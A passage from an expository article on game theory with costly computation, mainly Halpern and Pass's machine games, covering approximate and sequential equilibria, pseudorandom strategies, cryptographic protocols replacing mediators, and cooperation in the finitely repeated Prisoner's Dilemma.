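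In this version the players can come extremely close to an equilibrium. Suppose a player gives up after *n* pairs of tails and plays rock. Her overall probability of playing rock is then 4⁻ⁿ higher than her probability of playing scissors, so an opponent who always plays paper gains 4⁻ⁿ on average. This gain is ¼ for *n* = 1 and less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ for *n* = 5,000, which takes at most 10,000 tosses.

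With a direct charge for computation, how close the players can come to equilibrium depends on the size of the charge. If randomising costs *c* more than a fixed move, and *c* is at most 1, mixing evenly is a *c*-equilibrium, because a player who switches against an even mixture gains only the cost she saves. No smaller ε works, since a player who randomises can gain at least *c* by switching to a fixed move, and if both players use fixed moves, one of them can gain at least 1 by switching. The approximation is useful when *c* = 0.01 but much less so when *c* = 1, as in the original example, because ε is then as large as the stake.

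Halpern and Pass justify approximate equilibria by adding a cost of switching programs. If switching costs slightly more than ε, every ε-equilibrium becomes an exact one. They find this most convincing when anyone can download the equilibrium program but would have to write any other program themselves.

### When randomising is free

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium does exist if players can randomise for free. Their theorem has four conditions:

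- Players choose from a finite list of deterministic programs, or pick one from it at random.
- There are finitely many types.
- The probabilities and utilities are *computable*, meaning that some program can approximate them to any accuracy.
- A player who picks a program at random pays only for running the one she picks.

The proof first treats each program on the list as a move whose payoff is its expected utility with costs included. The result is an ordinary finite game, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium in which each player picks each program with a fixed probability.

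If a game has an equilibrium, it has one whose probabilities a program can compute, even if the probabilities in some other equilibria are not computable. This is because the conditions for an equilibrium are a finite set of inequalities between polynomials in the probabilities. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg, any such set that has a solution in the real numbers also has one in the computable numbers.

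A program with a fair coin can pick with exactly these probabilities. It reads its tosses as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and stops once they determine which move's interval contains the number. If each move has probability ⅓, the digits 0, 0 put the number below ¼, which is in the lowest third, so the program plays rock. The digits 0, 1 put it between ¼ and ½, where it could be on either side of ⅓, so the program needs another toss. It needs three tosses on average, but no fixed number is always enough, which is why the theorem needs randomising to be free.

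The theorem allows the deterministic programs to have different costs. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the program for scissors costs 0.3 and the other two are free. In equilibrium, each player plays rock with probability 0.233, paper with 0.433 and scissors with 0.333. Rock earns 0.333 − 0.433 = −0.1, paper earns 0.233 − 0.333 = −0.1, and scissors earns 0.433 − 0.233 − 0.3 = −0.1, so nobody can gain by switching. The players use scissors as often as they would if it were free, because they play paper often enough for scissors to earn as much as the other two after its cost.

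Randomising takes a computer very little computation, but people are bad at producing random sequences. Halpern and Pass also mention an interpretation of randomised strategies due to the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which each player uses a definite program and the probabilities describe what the others believe about her choice. If a third of all opponents always play rock, a third always play paper and a third always play scissors, a player who meets one at random faces an even mixture, even though no opponent randomises.

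### Races and hard limits

A game can also lack a Nash equilibrium when its players have a limit on computation but lose no utility for computing within it. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) gives two examples.

In one of them, two players face a sequence of ever larger games. In game *n*, both receive the same list of puzzles. To solve a puzzle, a player must find an input that gives a stated output of a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Trying every possible input takes about *n* steps for the first puzzle, *n*² for the second, *n*³ for the third, and so on. Whoever solves more puzzles wins. A player may use any program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, however large that power is.

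If there are one-way functions that are hard enough to reverse, any given program can solve only a limited number of the puzzles when *n* is large. The opponent can always choose a program with a higher power and solve more. The game therefore has no equilibrium, much like a contest to name the largest number, where every answer loses to a larger one. However large ε is, the payoffs can be chosen so that the game has no ε-equilibrium either. Halpern and colleagues compare it to the race among Bitcoin miners, who keep buying faster machines to solve puzzles that earn them digital money.

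A charge for computation would limit this race. Suppose the winner takes 1 from the loser, and each puzzle costs 0.4 to solve. No player would solve six puzzles, because even if she won she would end up with 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, whereas she loses at most 1 by solving none. No pair of fixed numbers is stable, since a player who is tied can gain 0.6 by solving one more puzzle. But only programs that solve between zero and five puzzles are worth considering, so the existence theorem applies if randomising is free.

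The second example sets a fixed limit of *T* steps. Each player names heads or tails. Alice wins 1 if the two match, and Bob wins 1 if they don't. The players use their remaining steps to print characters, and whoever prints more wins a bonus of 1. Producing a random bit takes at least one step. With *T* = 10, a player who always names heads has nine steps left for printing, while one who randomises has at most eight. Against any strategy the opponent uses, some fixed call does at least as well in the matching game as randomising and leaves more steps for printing, so neither player will randomise. But if neither does, whoever loses the matching game can win it by switching calls.

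Randomising here uses steps that the players could use for something else, even though the game does not penalise it directly. In standard game theory, any mix of a player's best replies is also a best reply. Nash's theorem relies on this property, which fails when mixing uses up something of value. Restricting the players to finitely many programs would not solve this problem.

The later version of the paper, Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2019), *On the Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, adds the result that every such sequence of games has an ε-equilibrium if players may use any program, however slow. So these examples lack an approximate equilibrium only because the players' running time is limited.

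### Randomising to save time

In a standard game, a player who randomises in equilibrium could do equally well by always playing any one of the moves she mixes, because each has the same expected payoff against her opponents' strategies. An equilibrium is *strict* if each player would do worse with any other strategy, so no equilibrium with randomising is strict in a standard game.

Halpern and Pass call this a common criticism of such equilibria and suggest that it need not apply when computation is costly. In practice, the quickest tests for whether a large number is prime use random numbers. Suppose that in the primality bet, running any program is free until some deadline and expensive after it. A randomised test might finish in time with a very small chance of error, while every reliable deterministic test is too slow. The player would then have a positive reason to randomise.

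The example doesn't quite establish this, because a deterministic test need not be right about every number. The randomised test's expected utility is an average over its possible coin tosses, so at least one sequence of tosses must do at least as well, on average, over the numbers the player might face. A programmer could write this sequence into the program, which would then be deterministic and no slower. The randomised test is strictly better only if storing or finding the sequence also lowers the player's utility. Halpern and Pass's framework allows for this, but in their example only running time lowers utility.

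### Telling a mediator less than everything

Players sometimes use a *mediator*, a trusted party that receives a private message from each of them and sends each a reply. An auctioneer who takes sealed bids is one example. According to the *revelation principle*, if players can achieve an outcome in equilibrium with some mediator, they can also achieve it in an equilibrium where they truthfully report their whole type to a mediator and follow its advice. People who design auctions or voting rules can therefore ignore every design except those that ask for full and honest reports.

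The principle fails if sending a full report lowers a player's payoff too much. In Halpern and Pass's example, two players each receive an *n*-bit number. The two numbers are either identical or agree in at most *k* places, where *k* is much smaller than *n*. A player earns 1 if she sends at most *k* + 1 bits and correctly says whether the numbers are identical, and 0 otherwise.

A mediator can ask each player for her first *k* + 1 digits and announce whether they match. Different numbers agree in at most *k* places, so they differ within the first *k* + 1. With *n* = 8 and *k* = 2, for example, the numbers 10110010 and 10001101 agree in the first two places and differ in the third, so three digits from each player are enough to tell them apart. If both players send these digits and repeat the mediator's answer, each earns 1, the most she can get. A player who reports all eight digits earns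 0, so reporting every digit is not an equilibrium with any mediator.

The assumption that players may as well report everything fails in this example, even though nobody lies. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm had made a similar point in 2004. When reports are costly to prepare or send, a designer also has to consider mechanisms that ask for only part of what the players know.

### Random enough for the opponent

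A tennis player who always serves to the same side is easy to beat, so she should vary her serves unpredictably. If randomising well takes a lot of effort, serves that only look random may be good enough. Halpern and Pass make this precise with an idea from cryptography.

A *pseudorandom generator* is a deterministic function that turns a short random string, called the *seed*, into a longer string that is hard to predict. A generator that turns ℓ₀ bits into ℓ bits is a (*T*, ε)-generator if no program whose size and running time are at most *T* can guess the next bit from the earlier ones with probability above ½ + ε. These generators exist if certain problems, such as factoring products of large primes, are as hard as most cryptographers believe.

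The match consists of ℓ serves, each to the left or the right. Before each serve, the receiver may guess the side. He wins 1 point from the server if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong. If he doesn't guess, neither player scores. The server can toss up to ℓ₀ coins for free, but tossing more costs more than she could earn in the match. The receiver pays nothing if he never guesses, and εℓ + 1 if he guesses with a program that stays within *T*. A more powerful program costs more than he could earn in the match.

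In the equilibrium that Halpern and Pass describe, the server tosses ℓ₀ coins, runs the result through the generator and serves accordingly, and the receiver never guesses. A guess is right with probability at most ½ + ε, so it earns at most (½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε on average. With 100 serves and ε = 0.001, guessing every time gains the receiver at most 0.2, and the fee is 1.1. But the fee is too low if εℓ exceeds 1. With 100 serves and ε = 0.02, guessing could gain 4, and the fee is only 3. A fee of 2εℓ would always be enough.

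The serves are not truly random, and a receiver with enough computing power could exploit this. A 20-bit seed has about a million possible values. After 30 serves, almost certainly only one seed would fit what the receiver had seen, and he could use it to predict the rest of the match. The equilibrium holds because finding the seed would cost him more than he could win.

The equilibrium also depends on the generator being free for the server to run. If the receiver never guesses, the server scores 0 wherever she serves. If the generator were even slightly costly, she would stop using it and always serve left. The receiver would then start to guess left, and the two would be in the same situation as the rock-paper-scissors players.

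Halpern and Pass use the model to explain a finding about professional tennis. In 2001, the economists Mark Walker and John Wooders reported that professionals vary their serves but switch sides too often for each serve to be independent of the last. On Halpern and Pass's account, randomising properly would take some of the server's concentration, and looking for patterns would take some of the receiver's, so a weakly random sequence can be good enough.

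This explanation works only if the receiver's costs are quite high. A good generator defeats every predictor within the limit *T*, but excessive switching is about the simplest pattern there is. Suppose a server switches sides 60% of the time. A receiver who always guesses the opposite of the last serve is right 60% of the time and gains 0.2 per serve in the simplified game, or about 20 points over 100 serves. The serves would be random enough only if remembering the last one cost him more than he gains. One way to test this would be to measure how much receivers gain after being told about the pattern.

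### Replacing a trusted mediator

Trustworthy mediators are often hard to find, so cryptographers design *protocols*, rules for exchanging messages that let players do without a mediator. Suppose two firms want to know whether both are willing to merge. A mediator could take a private yes or no from each and announce only whether both said yes. A firm that said no would learn nothing about the other's answer. A protocol should let the firms learn the same result, and nothing more, by exchanging messages directly.

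Cryptographers and game theorists judge such protocols differently. The cryptographic definition ignores incentives. Some players may be malicious, and a protocol is secure if they can't learn more or influence the result more than they could with the mediator. As with zero-knowledge proofs, security is proved using a simulator, which here is a program that talks only to the mediator. For every way of cheating in the protocol, there must be a simulator that produces the same effect. The usual game-theoretic definition, which doesn't account for computation, assumes that players follow their interests and requires the protocol to preserve equilibria. If reporting honestly to the mediator is an equilibrium, following the protocol must be one too.

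Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, combine the two. In their definition, a protocol *universally implements* a mediator if it preserves honest play in every machine game of a given class, up to a gain of ε, and leads to the same actions. This rules out leaks without mentioning privacy. Suppose one firm says no to the merger, and the protocol reveals to it that the other firm said yes. Some game in the class would let the first firm profit from knowing this. In that game, the other firm might be willing to answer the mediator honestly but not to use the protocol.

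Halpern and Pass's main theorem is that, under certain conditions, a strong form of universal implementation is equivalent to a form of cryptographic security. The strong form also requires that any player who prefers doing nothing to using the mediator also prefers doing nothing to using the protocol. To see why security removes the incentive to cheat, suppose a player could gain by cheating in the protocol. The simulator would then let her achieve the same thing with the mediator, with a similar amount of computation, so honest reporting to the mediator would not have been an equilibrium.

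Because of the words "at a similar cost", the theorem requires *precise* security, a notion due to Silvio Micali and Pass, in which the simulator's cost has to stay close to the cheater's in each run. This is stricter than the traditional standard, which compares only the longest time the cheater and the simulator might take. Suppose a way of cheating gains 5, and each step of computation costs 0.01. If the cheater takes 10 steps in 99 runs out of 100 and 1,000 steps in the other, its average cost is about 0.2. A simulator that always takes 1,000 steps meets the traditional standard, but it costs 10. Cheating would then be worth 4.8 in the protocol and −5 with the mediator, so honest play could be an equilibrium with the mediator but not in the protocol.

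Even a precise simulator may be somewhat slower than the cheater. Halpern and Pass therefore require the protocol to preserve only those equilibria that would remain equilibria if the players' computers became faster by a corresponding amount.

The theorem's two main conditions on costs are that players never prefer to compute more and that following the protocol costs as much as using the mediator. Without the second condition, some players would find the mediator worth using but not the protocol. The second condition holds if the first several thousand steps are free and the protocol stays within them, or if the mediator charges a fee equal to the protocol's cost.

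The theorem shows that if a protocol has to work in essentially every game, it is no easier to design for self-interested players than for malicious ones. This is because, for any harm a malicious player could do, there is some game in which a self-interested player gains by doing it. Halpern and Pass point out that designers often know more than this about the players' interests, and can then use simpler protocols.

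Suppose the others can punish a player they catch cheating. Let honest play be worth β to her, punishment α, and undetected cheating at most 1. If the protocol catches a cheater with probability *q*, cheating earns at most (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × α. This is no more than β as long as

*q* ≥ (1 − β)/(1 − α).

With α = 0, catching half of all cheaters is enough when β = ½, and catching one in ten is enough when β = 0.9. Protocols that only have to catch some cheaters can be much more efficient than those that make cheating impossible.

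Punishment also helps with fairness, which requires that either both players get the result or neither does. For many tasks, no two-player protocol can guarantee this, because one player may get the result first and break off. But the other player can see this happen, and if she can punish her partner by more than he gained, breaking off isn't worthwhile. A protocol that lets players break off is then good enough.

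## Repeated and sequential games with limited memory or time

Punishment deters cheating only if there is a later round in which to carry it out. This is a problem when players know how long their game will last. The standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. Halpern and Pass use these payoffs, with player 1's listed first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
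|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

In any single round, defecting earns 2 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the game lasts *N* rounds, both players defect in the last one because nothing follows it. Defecting in the round before therefore can't make the last round any worse, so both defect there too. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to each earlier round, and in every Nash equilibrium both players defect throughout. Over 20 rounds, each player gets −60, whereas steady cooperation would have given each 60. People in experiments often cooperate anyway.

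### Limiting states and charging for them

Neyman's 1985 remedy was to limit the number of states in each player's automaton. The simplest case is a limit of at least two states but fewer than *N*, the number of rounds. Two states are enough for *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The only profitable deviation against tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which requires *N* states to count the rounds. Two tit-for-tat automata are therefore in equilibrium under this limit, and they cooperate in every round.

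Neyman also proved that cooperation can survive even when the automata have enough states to count the rounds. For any whole number *k*, if the game is long enough and both limits lie between the *k*th root of *N* and *Nᵏ*, some equilibrium gives each player an average of at least 3 − 1/*k* per round. According to Halpern and Pass, the players in such equilibria act randomly for a short stretch and then remember what happened, which takes up states they could otherwise use to count rounds.

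In 1994 the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that players can still come close to full cooperation if the limit on states grows more slowly than exponentially with *N*, but can only defect if they have exponentially many states. With 2ᴺ − 1 states, about a million for a 20-round game, an automaton can have a separate state for every sequence of moves the opponent might have made, so it can carry out any strategy. The limit then has no effect, and backward induction applies again.

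Halpern and Pass doubt that this explains why people cooperate, because the equilibria are complicated and need large automata. Their objection is weaker against the simple case where both players use tit for tat. But that case requires that neither player can count to *N*, which is implausible for a person playing ten rounds.

In Rubinstein's 1986 model of infinitely repeated games, players choose automata with any number of states. Each player wants the highest average payoff and, among automata that achieve it, prefers the one with the fewest states. Because of this preference, two tit-for-tat automata are no longer in equilibrium. They always cooperate and never enter the state for defecting, so either player can drop that state without lowering their payoff. In Rubinstein's equilibria, every automaton uses all its states.

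Players can still cooperate if they carry out their threat to defect before they start cooperating. Suppose each automaton starts by defecting, switches to cooperating once the other has defected too, and goes back to defecting if the other defects again. Both defect in round 1 and then cooperate. Against such an automaton, always cooperating earns −5 a round and always defecting averages 1, so a player who wants an average of 3 needs both states. But Rubinstein also let players replace their automata during the game. After round 1, a player would drop the defecting state, since she wouldn't need it again. Under his stricter condition, players have to keep interrupting their cooperation, because they would drop any state they stopped using.

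### Tit for tat when memory has a price

Halpern and Pass return to the game with a known last round and charge for memory. Each player's program receives the opponent's last move as an input, so tit for tat needs only one state and no memory. Any program that uses memory loses at least α. A payoff in round *m* counts for *dᵐ* of its face value, where the *discount factor* *d* is between ½ and 1. They prove that two players using tit for tat are in equilibrium if *N* is more than 2 and

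α ≥ 2*d*ᴺ.

Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat. A player who defects in round *k*, before the last round, gains 2 immediately. The opponent then defects in the next round, where she gets at most −3 instead of 3. The defection changes her total by at most 2*d*ᵏ − 6*d*ᵏ⁺¹, which is negative for any *d* above ⅓. Defecting only in the last round gains 2*d*ᴺ, but her program must then keep track of the round number, and the memory this takes lowers her utility by at least as much.

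A program without memory could still defect at random. It can't tell one round from another, so if it sometimes defects after seeing the opponent cooperate, it is at least as likely to do so for the first time before the last round as in it. If it first defects in the last round with probability *p*, its expected gain is at most

*p*(2*d*ᴺ + 2*d*ᴺ⁻¹ − 6*d*ᴺ) = *p* *d*ᴺ⁻¹(2 − 4*d*),

which is negative when *d* is above ½. This step requires more than two rounds, so that the program sees the opponent cooperate at least once before the last round.

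With *d* = 0.9, the price of memory has to be at least the following.

| Rounds | Lowest price that supports tit for tat | Each player's total from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.46 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 23.7 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 26.9 |

If the game is long enough, any positive penalty for counting rounds is enough to deter a player from defecting only in the last one. Tit for tat follows the same rule in round 3 as in round 19, so it can be in the same state in both. A program that defects only in round 20 has to be in a different state by then, so it must keep count through the first 19 rounds.

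The memory cost needed to support tit for tat falls so quickly because of discounting. The cost itself is not discounted, while the gain from defecting in the last round shrinks as that round moves further away. Without discounting, the gain is always 2, so a fixed memory cost below 2 cannot support tit for tat, however long the game is. Halpern and Pass note that a similar argument works without discounting if the cost of memory grows without limit as *N* increases.

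The result also requires that a program can react to the opponent's last move without lowering its player's payoff. If reacting did lower the payoff, a player facing tit for tat would do better by always cooperating, and the opponent could then safely defect throughout. Rubinstein's unused state creates the same problem. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because always defecting needs no memory either, so the model allows cooperation but does not predict it.

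Halpern and Pass add that cooperation can survive even if using memory reduces only one player's payoff. That player uses tit for tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. The reduction has to be larger than when it applies to both players. A player who knows that her opponent will defect in round *N* has nothing to lose by defecting in round *N* − 1, so counting rounds would gain her 2*d*ᴺ⁻¹ + 2*d*ᴺ. For 20 rounds and *d* = 0.9, that is about 0.51 instead of 0.24.

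### What people do in the laboratory

Halpern and Pass propose testing their explanation by showing players a counter with the number of rounds left. If players behave differently with the counter, remembering the round number probably takes them effort. If reading the counter takes no effort, the model no longer supports tit for tat, because players can wait until the last round to defect without remembering the round number.

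The best evidence on how people play this game comes from *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018), which reanalyses earlier experiments and reports a new one. Embrey and colleagues varied the payoffs and the number of rounds but not the presence of a counter, so they did not run the test that Halpern and Pass had in mind. Their results still bear on the explanation. If people used backward induction, they would defect from the start whatever the payoffs and number of rounds, but both significantly affected how much people cooperated at first.

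They also found that, with experience, subjects came to use *threshold strategies*. Subjects cooperated as long as the other player did, up to a certain round, and defected from then on. As they played more games, the first defection came earlier.

A player must know which round it is to follow a threshold strategy. These subjects knew, either from a display or from their own count, and still cooperated early on, so the effort of counting can't explain their cooperation. That explanation was never likely for short laboratory games. They last a few minutes, so discounting hardly matters, and counting to about eight would have to reduce a player's payoff by close to the full 2, two-thirds of what a player earns from a round of cooperation. The explanation is more plausible for long games where nobody announces the round.

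*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) offers a different explanation, in which players are unsure about each other's options, motives or behaviour. Suppose a player thinks that her opponent plays tit for tat with probability *q* and otherwise always defects. She compares defecting throughout with playing tit for tat herself until the last round and then defecting. Against a tit-for-tat player, each plan earns 5 in one round. In each of the other *N* − 1 rounds, the second plan earns 3 and the first −3, so the second earns 6(*N* − 1) more in total. Against a constant defector, the second plan loses 2 in round 1 and nothing afterwards. It is therefore better if

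6(*N* − 1)*q* > 2(1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/(3*N* − 2).

*q* has to be above ¼ with two rounds, but 1/58 is enough with 20. Even with unlimited memory, she can cooperate if she thinks there is a slight chance that the other player will reciprocate.

This fits the laboratory evidence better. Embrey and colleagues found that a threshold of this kind, the belief at which always defecting stops being the better choice, accounts for an important part of the differences in early cooperation. Experience would also lead players to defect earlier, since a player whose opponents have defected in round 8 has a reason to defect in round 7 next time.

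Halpern and Pass also cite the success of tit for tat in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argues that cooperation succeeded in Axelrod's best-known simulation because the set of strategies was restricted. In Nachbar's own simulations of the finite game, partial cooperation could flourish for a long time, but other strategies eventually exploited cooperation and drove it out.

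### Whether equilibria are hard to find

If the game has no last round, backward induction can't begin. With the payoffs above, two players who cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever, are in equilibrium if *d* is at least ¼. The *folk theorem* generalises this. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any individually rational outcome, meaning any average of the game's payoffs that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself whatever the others did. They follow an agreed schedule of moves, and if one player departs from it, the others hold her down to that guaranteed amount from then on.

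Michael Littman and Peter Stone showed in 2005 that finding an equilibrium of a repeated game is easy for two players. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proved that it is probably not easy for three or more, even though repeated games have so many equilibria.

Working out the punishment can be hard. Borgs and colleagues construct a game from a map-colouring problem, in which each of *n* points must be given one of three colours so that no two linked points match. Players 1 and 2 each name a point and a colour. Player 3 wins 1 if she guesses the point that one of them named, or if they gave one point two colours or two linked points the same colour. If a valid colouring exists, players 1 and 2 can memorise it, pick points at random, and hold player 3's expected winnings to 1/*n*. If none exists, she can always get at least 1/*n* + 1/(3*n*²). Anyone who could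 calculate the harshest punishment could therefore tell whether a valid colouring exists, which is a famously hard problem.

Borgs and colleagues also showed that players can't avoid this calculation by using some other equilibrium. They take any game and add a player called the *kibitzer*, after the onlooker who tells card players what they should have done. In each round, the kibitzer names a player and an alternative move. That player pays him whatever she would have gained by making that move, or collects from him whatever she would have lost. These transfers replace the original payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players cooperate, the kibitzer names one of them, suggests defecting, and collects 5 − 3 = 2.

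Every player in the new game can guarantee at least 0, and the payoffs always add up to 0, so every player gets exactly 0 in every equilibrium. The kibitzer therefore has no profitable suggestion in any round, so the others play a Nash equilibrium of the original one-round game each time. This makes finding an equilibrium of the repeated game with three players at least as hard as finding one of a one-round game with two. Computer scientists have strong evidence, but no proof, that no fast method exists for the one-round problem. The result also covers approximate equilibria.

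### Punishing with a shared secret

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. We care whether equilibria are easy to find partly because real players have limited computing power. But Borgs and colleagues require a strategy to withstand every deviation, including ones that no player could compute in a reasonable time. Halpern and colleagues limit the computing power of deviating players too, and they find a fast method for computing an approximate equilibrium.

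Their method depends on these assumptions:

- Every player, including one who deviates, uses a program that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the game's size and the round number.
- Programs can remember their own earlier computations and coin tosses. The programs of Borgs and colleagues know only the history of moves.
- Secure *public-key encryption* exists. In such a scheme, anyone can encrypt a message with a player's public key, but only her private key will decrypt it.
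- Everyone sees every move, and the players have no other way to communicate.
- The discount factor is close enough to 1.

The colouring game shows why a shared secret helps. Suppose players 1 and 2 could secretly agree on a random point before each round. Both would name that point and say "red". Their answers would always be consistent, and player 3 would guess the point only once in *n* tries on average, whether or not the map can be coloured. The harshest punishment was hard to calculate only because the two players had to randomise independently. If they can randomise together, linear programming, a standard technique, finds it quickly.

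Two players who share a secret can also defend themselves against the kibitzer with a *correlated equilibrium* instead of a Nash equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a joint lottery over pairs of moves in which neither player gains by ignoring the move she draws. Linear programming finds one quickly too, and if the kibitzer can't see the draw, no suggestion earns him anything on average.

In Halpern and colleagues' equilibrium, the players repeat a fixed sequence of moves until someone deviates. The others then send each other messages through their moves, with some moves standing for 0 and the rest for 1. Each of these punishers sends a public key. One of them then picks a random seed, encrypts it with each of the other punishers' keys, and sends the results. The deviator sees these messages but can't decrypt them. From then on, the punishers feed the seed into a *pseudorandom function*,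 whose outputs a polynomial-time program can't distinguish from random ones. They use these outputs to choose the joint moves that punish the deviator forever.

A player who cheats may profit while the exchange lasts. Suppose it takes 1,000 rounds and she can earn 5 in each. If we scale payoffs so that earning 1 in every round forever is worth 1 in total, she gains up to 5,000 × (1 − *d*). To keep this below 0.01, *d* has to be at least 0.999998, so a payoff 300,000 rounds away must still count for more than half its value. The method is therefore efficient in the computer-science sense but requires extremely patient players. The guarantee also applies only to games above a certain size, because encryption is secure only when keys are long enough.

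The two theorems are consistent because they answer different questions. For players who are known to be limited, Halpern and colleagues have the better definition, because a deviation that nobody could find is no reason to abandon an agreement. Borgs and colleagues' result still matters to anyone who wants a strategy safe against opponents of unknown computational power.

Such problems can arise even in two-player games. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) examines games with equilibria in which a program can carry out one player's strategy, but no program is a best response to that strategy.

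### Threats that players would carry out

Punishing a cheat in this equilibrium may also hurt the punishers, so once someone has cheated, they might prefer not to punish. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) calls this problem the *empty threat*. A Nash equilibrium can include a harmful response to a move that nobody makes, and a player who sees that the response would be irrational may make the move. The usual remedy is to require a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the strategies are in equilibrium after every possible history, including those that should never occur.

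Halpern and colleagues adapt this to programs with memory by requiring that no player can gain more than a small amount by switching to another polynomial-time program, whatever has happened in the game and whatever is in the programs' memories. To meet this condition, they shorten the punishment to a fixed number of rounds, after which the players return to the agreed sequence. This is long enough to make cheating unprofitable and short enough that the punishers lose little by carrying it out.

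Encryption creates a further difficulty. For any public key, some program contains the matching private key. Nobody may be able to find that program, but a player who switched to it would know exactly how the others were about to punish her. Halpern and colleagues therefore have the players generate new keys for each punishment, so that such a program gains from at most one punishment.

### Choosing what to forget

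*Sequential equilibrium* is the usual requirement for games in which players don't see everything. Each player has beliefs about what has happened so far, and her strategy must be optimal given those beliefs at every point where she might have to move. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2019) extends the idea to machine games and treats the steps of a computation as moves. A player can then decide partway through a computation whether to continue it.

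In standard theory, the rules of the game determine which histories a player can tell apart, but in Halpern and Pass's model this depends on the machine she chooses. She knows only the machine's current state, so she can't distinguish two histories that lead to the same state. By choosing a machine with few states, she chooses to forget some of the history. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*, and it is rational when memory is costly. For example, the tit-for-tat player would gain by defecting in round 20, but her machine is in the same state as in round 5, so she can't tell the two rounds apart.

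Forgetting makes it unclear what "optimal at every point" means. Under the *ex ante* notion, the player commits to a machine before the game, and there must be no state at which she would want to change its behaviour, considering only changes that don't affect the cost of any other run. Under the *interim* notion, she may reconsider at any state she reaches, and she ignores what the change would have cost in runs that are no longer possible.

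Halpern and Pass show with an example that ex ante and interim equilibrium can disagree. A machine receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The simple machine earns 2 on input 0 and 4 on input 1, and costs nothing. A larger machine earns 3 on input 0 and 4 on input 1, but its extra state costs 0.75 on either input. The simple machine averages 3 and the larger one 2.75, so the player should choose the simple one. If she then learns that the input is 0, keeping the simple machine earns her 2, while switching to the larger one would earn 3 − 0.75 = 2.25. She now prefers to switch because she counts the cost of the extra state only on input 0, whereas before the game she counted it on both inputs. The simple machine is an ex ante equilibrium, but the game has no interim equilibrium.

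The disagreement disappears if changing what the machine does after reaching a state can't affect the cost of runs that never reach that state. Halpern and Pass call such costs *local*. Running time and memory actually used are local. Suppose the 0.75 cost applied only when the larger machine did its extra work, on input 0. The larger machine would then average ½ × 2.25 + ½ × 4 = 3.125, and the player would prefer it both before the game and after seeing the 0. If the extra work cost 1.25, she would prefer the simple machine at both times.

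A charge for the number of states is not local in general, but it becomes local if the player can switch only to machines with the same number of states. Halpern and Pass defend this restriction by comparing states to hardware and the rules for moving between them to software, since someone in the middle of a computation can change her program but can't buy a new computer.

These results assume that a player reconsiders when her machine first reaches a state. Tit for tat has only one state, which it enters in round 1, so reconsidering there is the same as choosing at the start. Halpern and Pass also mention a version in which the player checks her machine at a random moment, sees its state, and decides whether to replace it. She would then have to estimate how far the game had progressed. The two versions of reconsidering can differ even when costs are local.

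Charging for states also affects empty threats. If every unused state has a cost, equilibrium machines have no unused states, and Halpern and Pass prove that every Nash equilibrium is then an ex ante sequential equilibrium. An empty threat can still be part of a sequential equilibrium if the machine making it never learns when to carry it out. Suppose Alice can end a game at once, which gives her and Bob 1 each, or pass the move to Bob, who can then give them both 3 or both 0. Bob's threat to choose 0 is empty, since he would rather have 3. Suppose also that his machine prints "0" without reading the message about Alice's move. The machine is never in a state that reveals that she has passed, so there is no point at which Bob would want to change it. Alice does best to end the game, and the outcome is a sequential equilibrium under both notions, even when computation is free.

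If states are costly, the least costly machine stops immediately and prints nothing. In Halpern and Pass's version, printing nothing counts as ending the game for Alice and as choosing 0 for Bob, so the bad outcome is still an equilibrium. If it instead counted as passing for Alice and as choosing 3 for Bob, the same machines would earn them 3 each. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that the equilibria depend on how one translates a game into machines and messages, and they leave open which translation is right.

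## Translucent players and common belief in rationality

Computation reduces players' payoffs in machine games, but the players are still opaque. Each assumes that if she switched programs, the others would keep theirs. Halpern and Pass drop this assumption in their model of translucent players, which they introduce with the Prisoner's Dilemma between two firms. As before, suing earns a firm *r* and being sued costs it *p*. But each firm must now discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak in time for the other firm to respond. With *r* = 1 and *p* = 20, the payoffs are as follows.

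| | Firm 2 cooperates | Firm 2 sues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 cooperates** | 0, 0 | −20, 1 |
| **Firm 1 sues** | 1, −20 | −19, −19 |

Suppose firm 1 believes that firm 2 plans to cooperate, that a plan to sue would leak to firm 2 with probability *e*, and that firm 2 would respond to the leak by suing too. If firm 1 cooperates, it expects 0. If it sues, it gains *r* but loses *p* with probability *e*, so it expects *r* − *ep*. Cooperating is better if *ep* > *r*. With *r* = 1, *p* = 20 and *e* = 0.1, firm 1 expects 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1 from suing, so it cooperates. With the earlier penalty of 3, cooperating would be better only if the probability of a leak were above one third.

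A leak deters firm 1 only if firm 2 would otherwise have cooperated. If firm 1 thinks firm 2 plans to cooperate with probability *q*, the condition becomes *qep* > *r*, so with these numbers *q* has to be above ½. A firm that expects a lawsuit anyway has nothing to lose from a leak and should sue.

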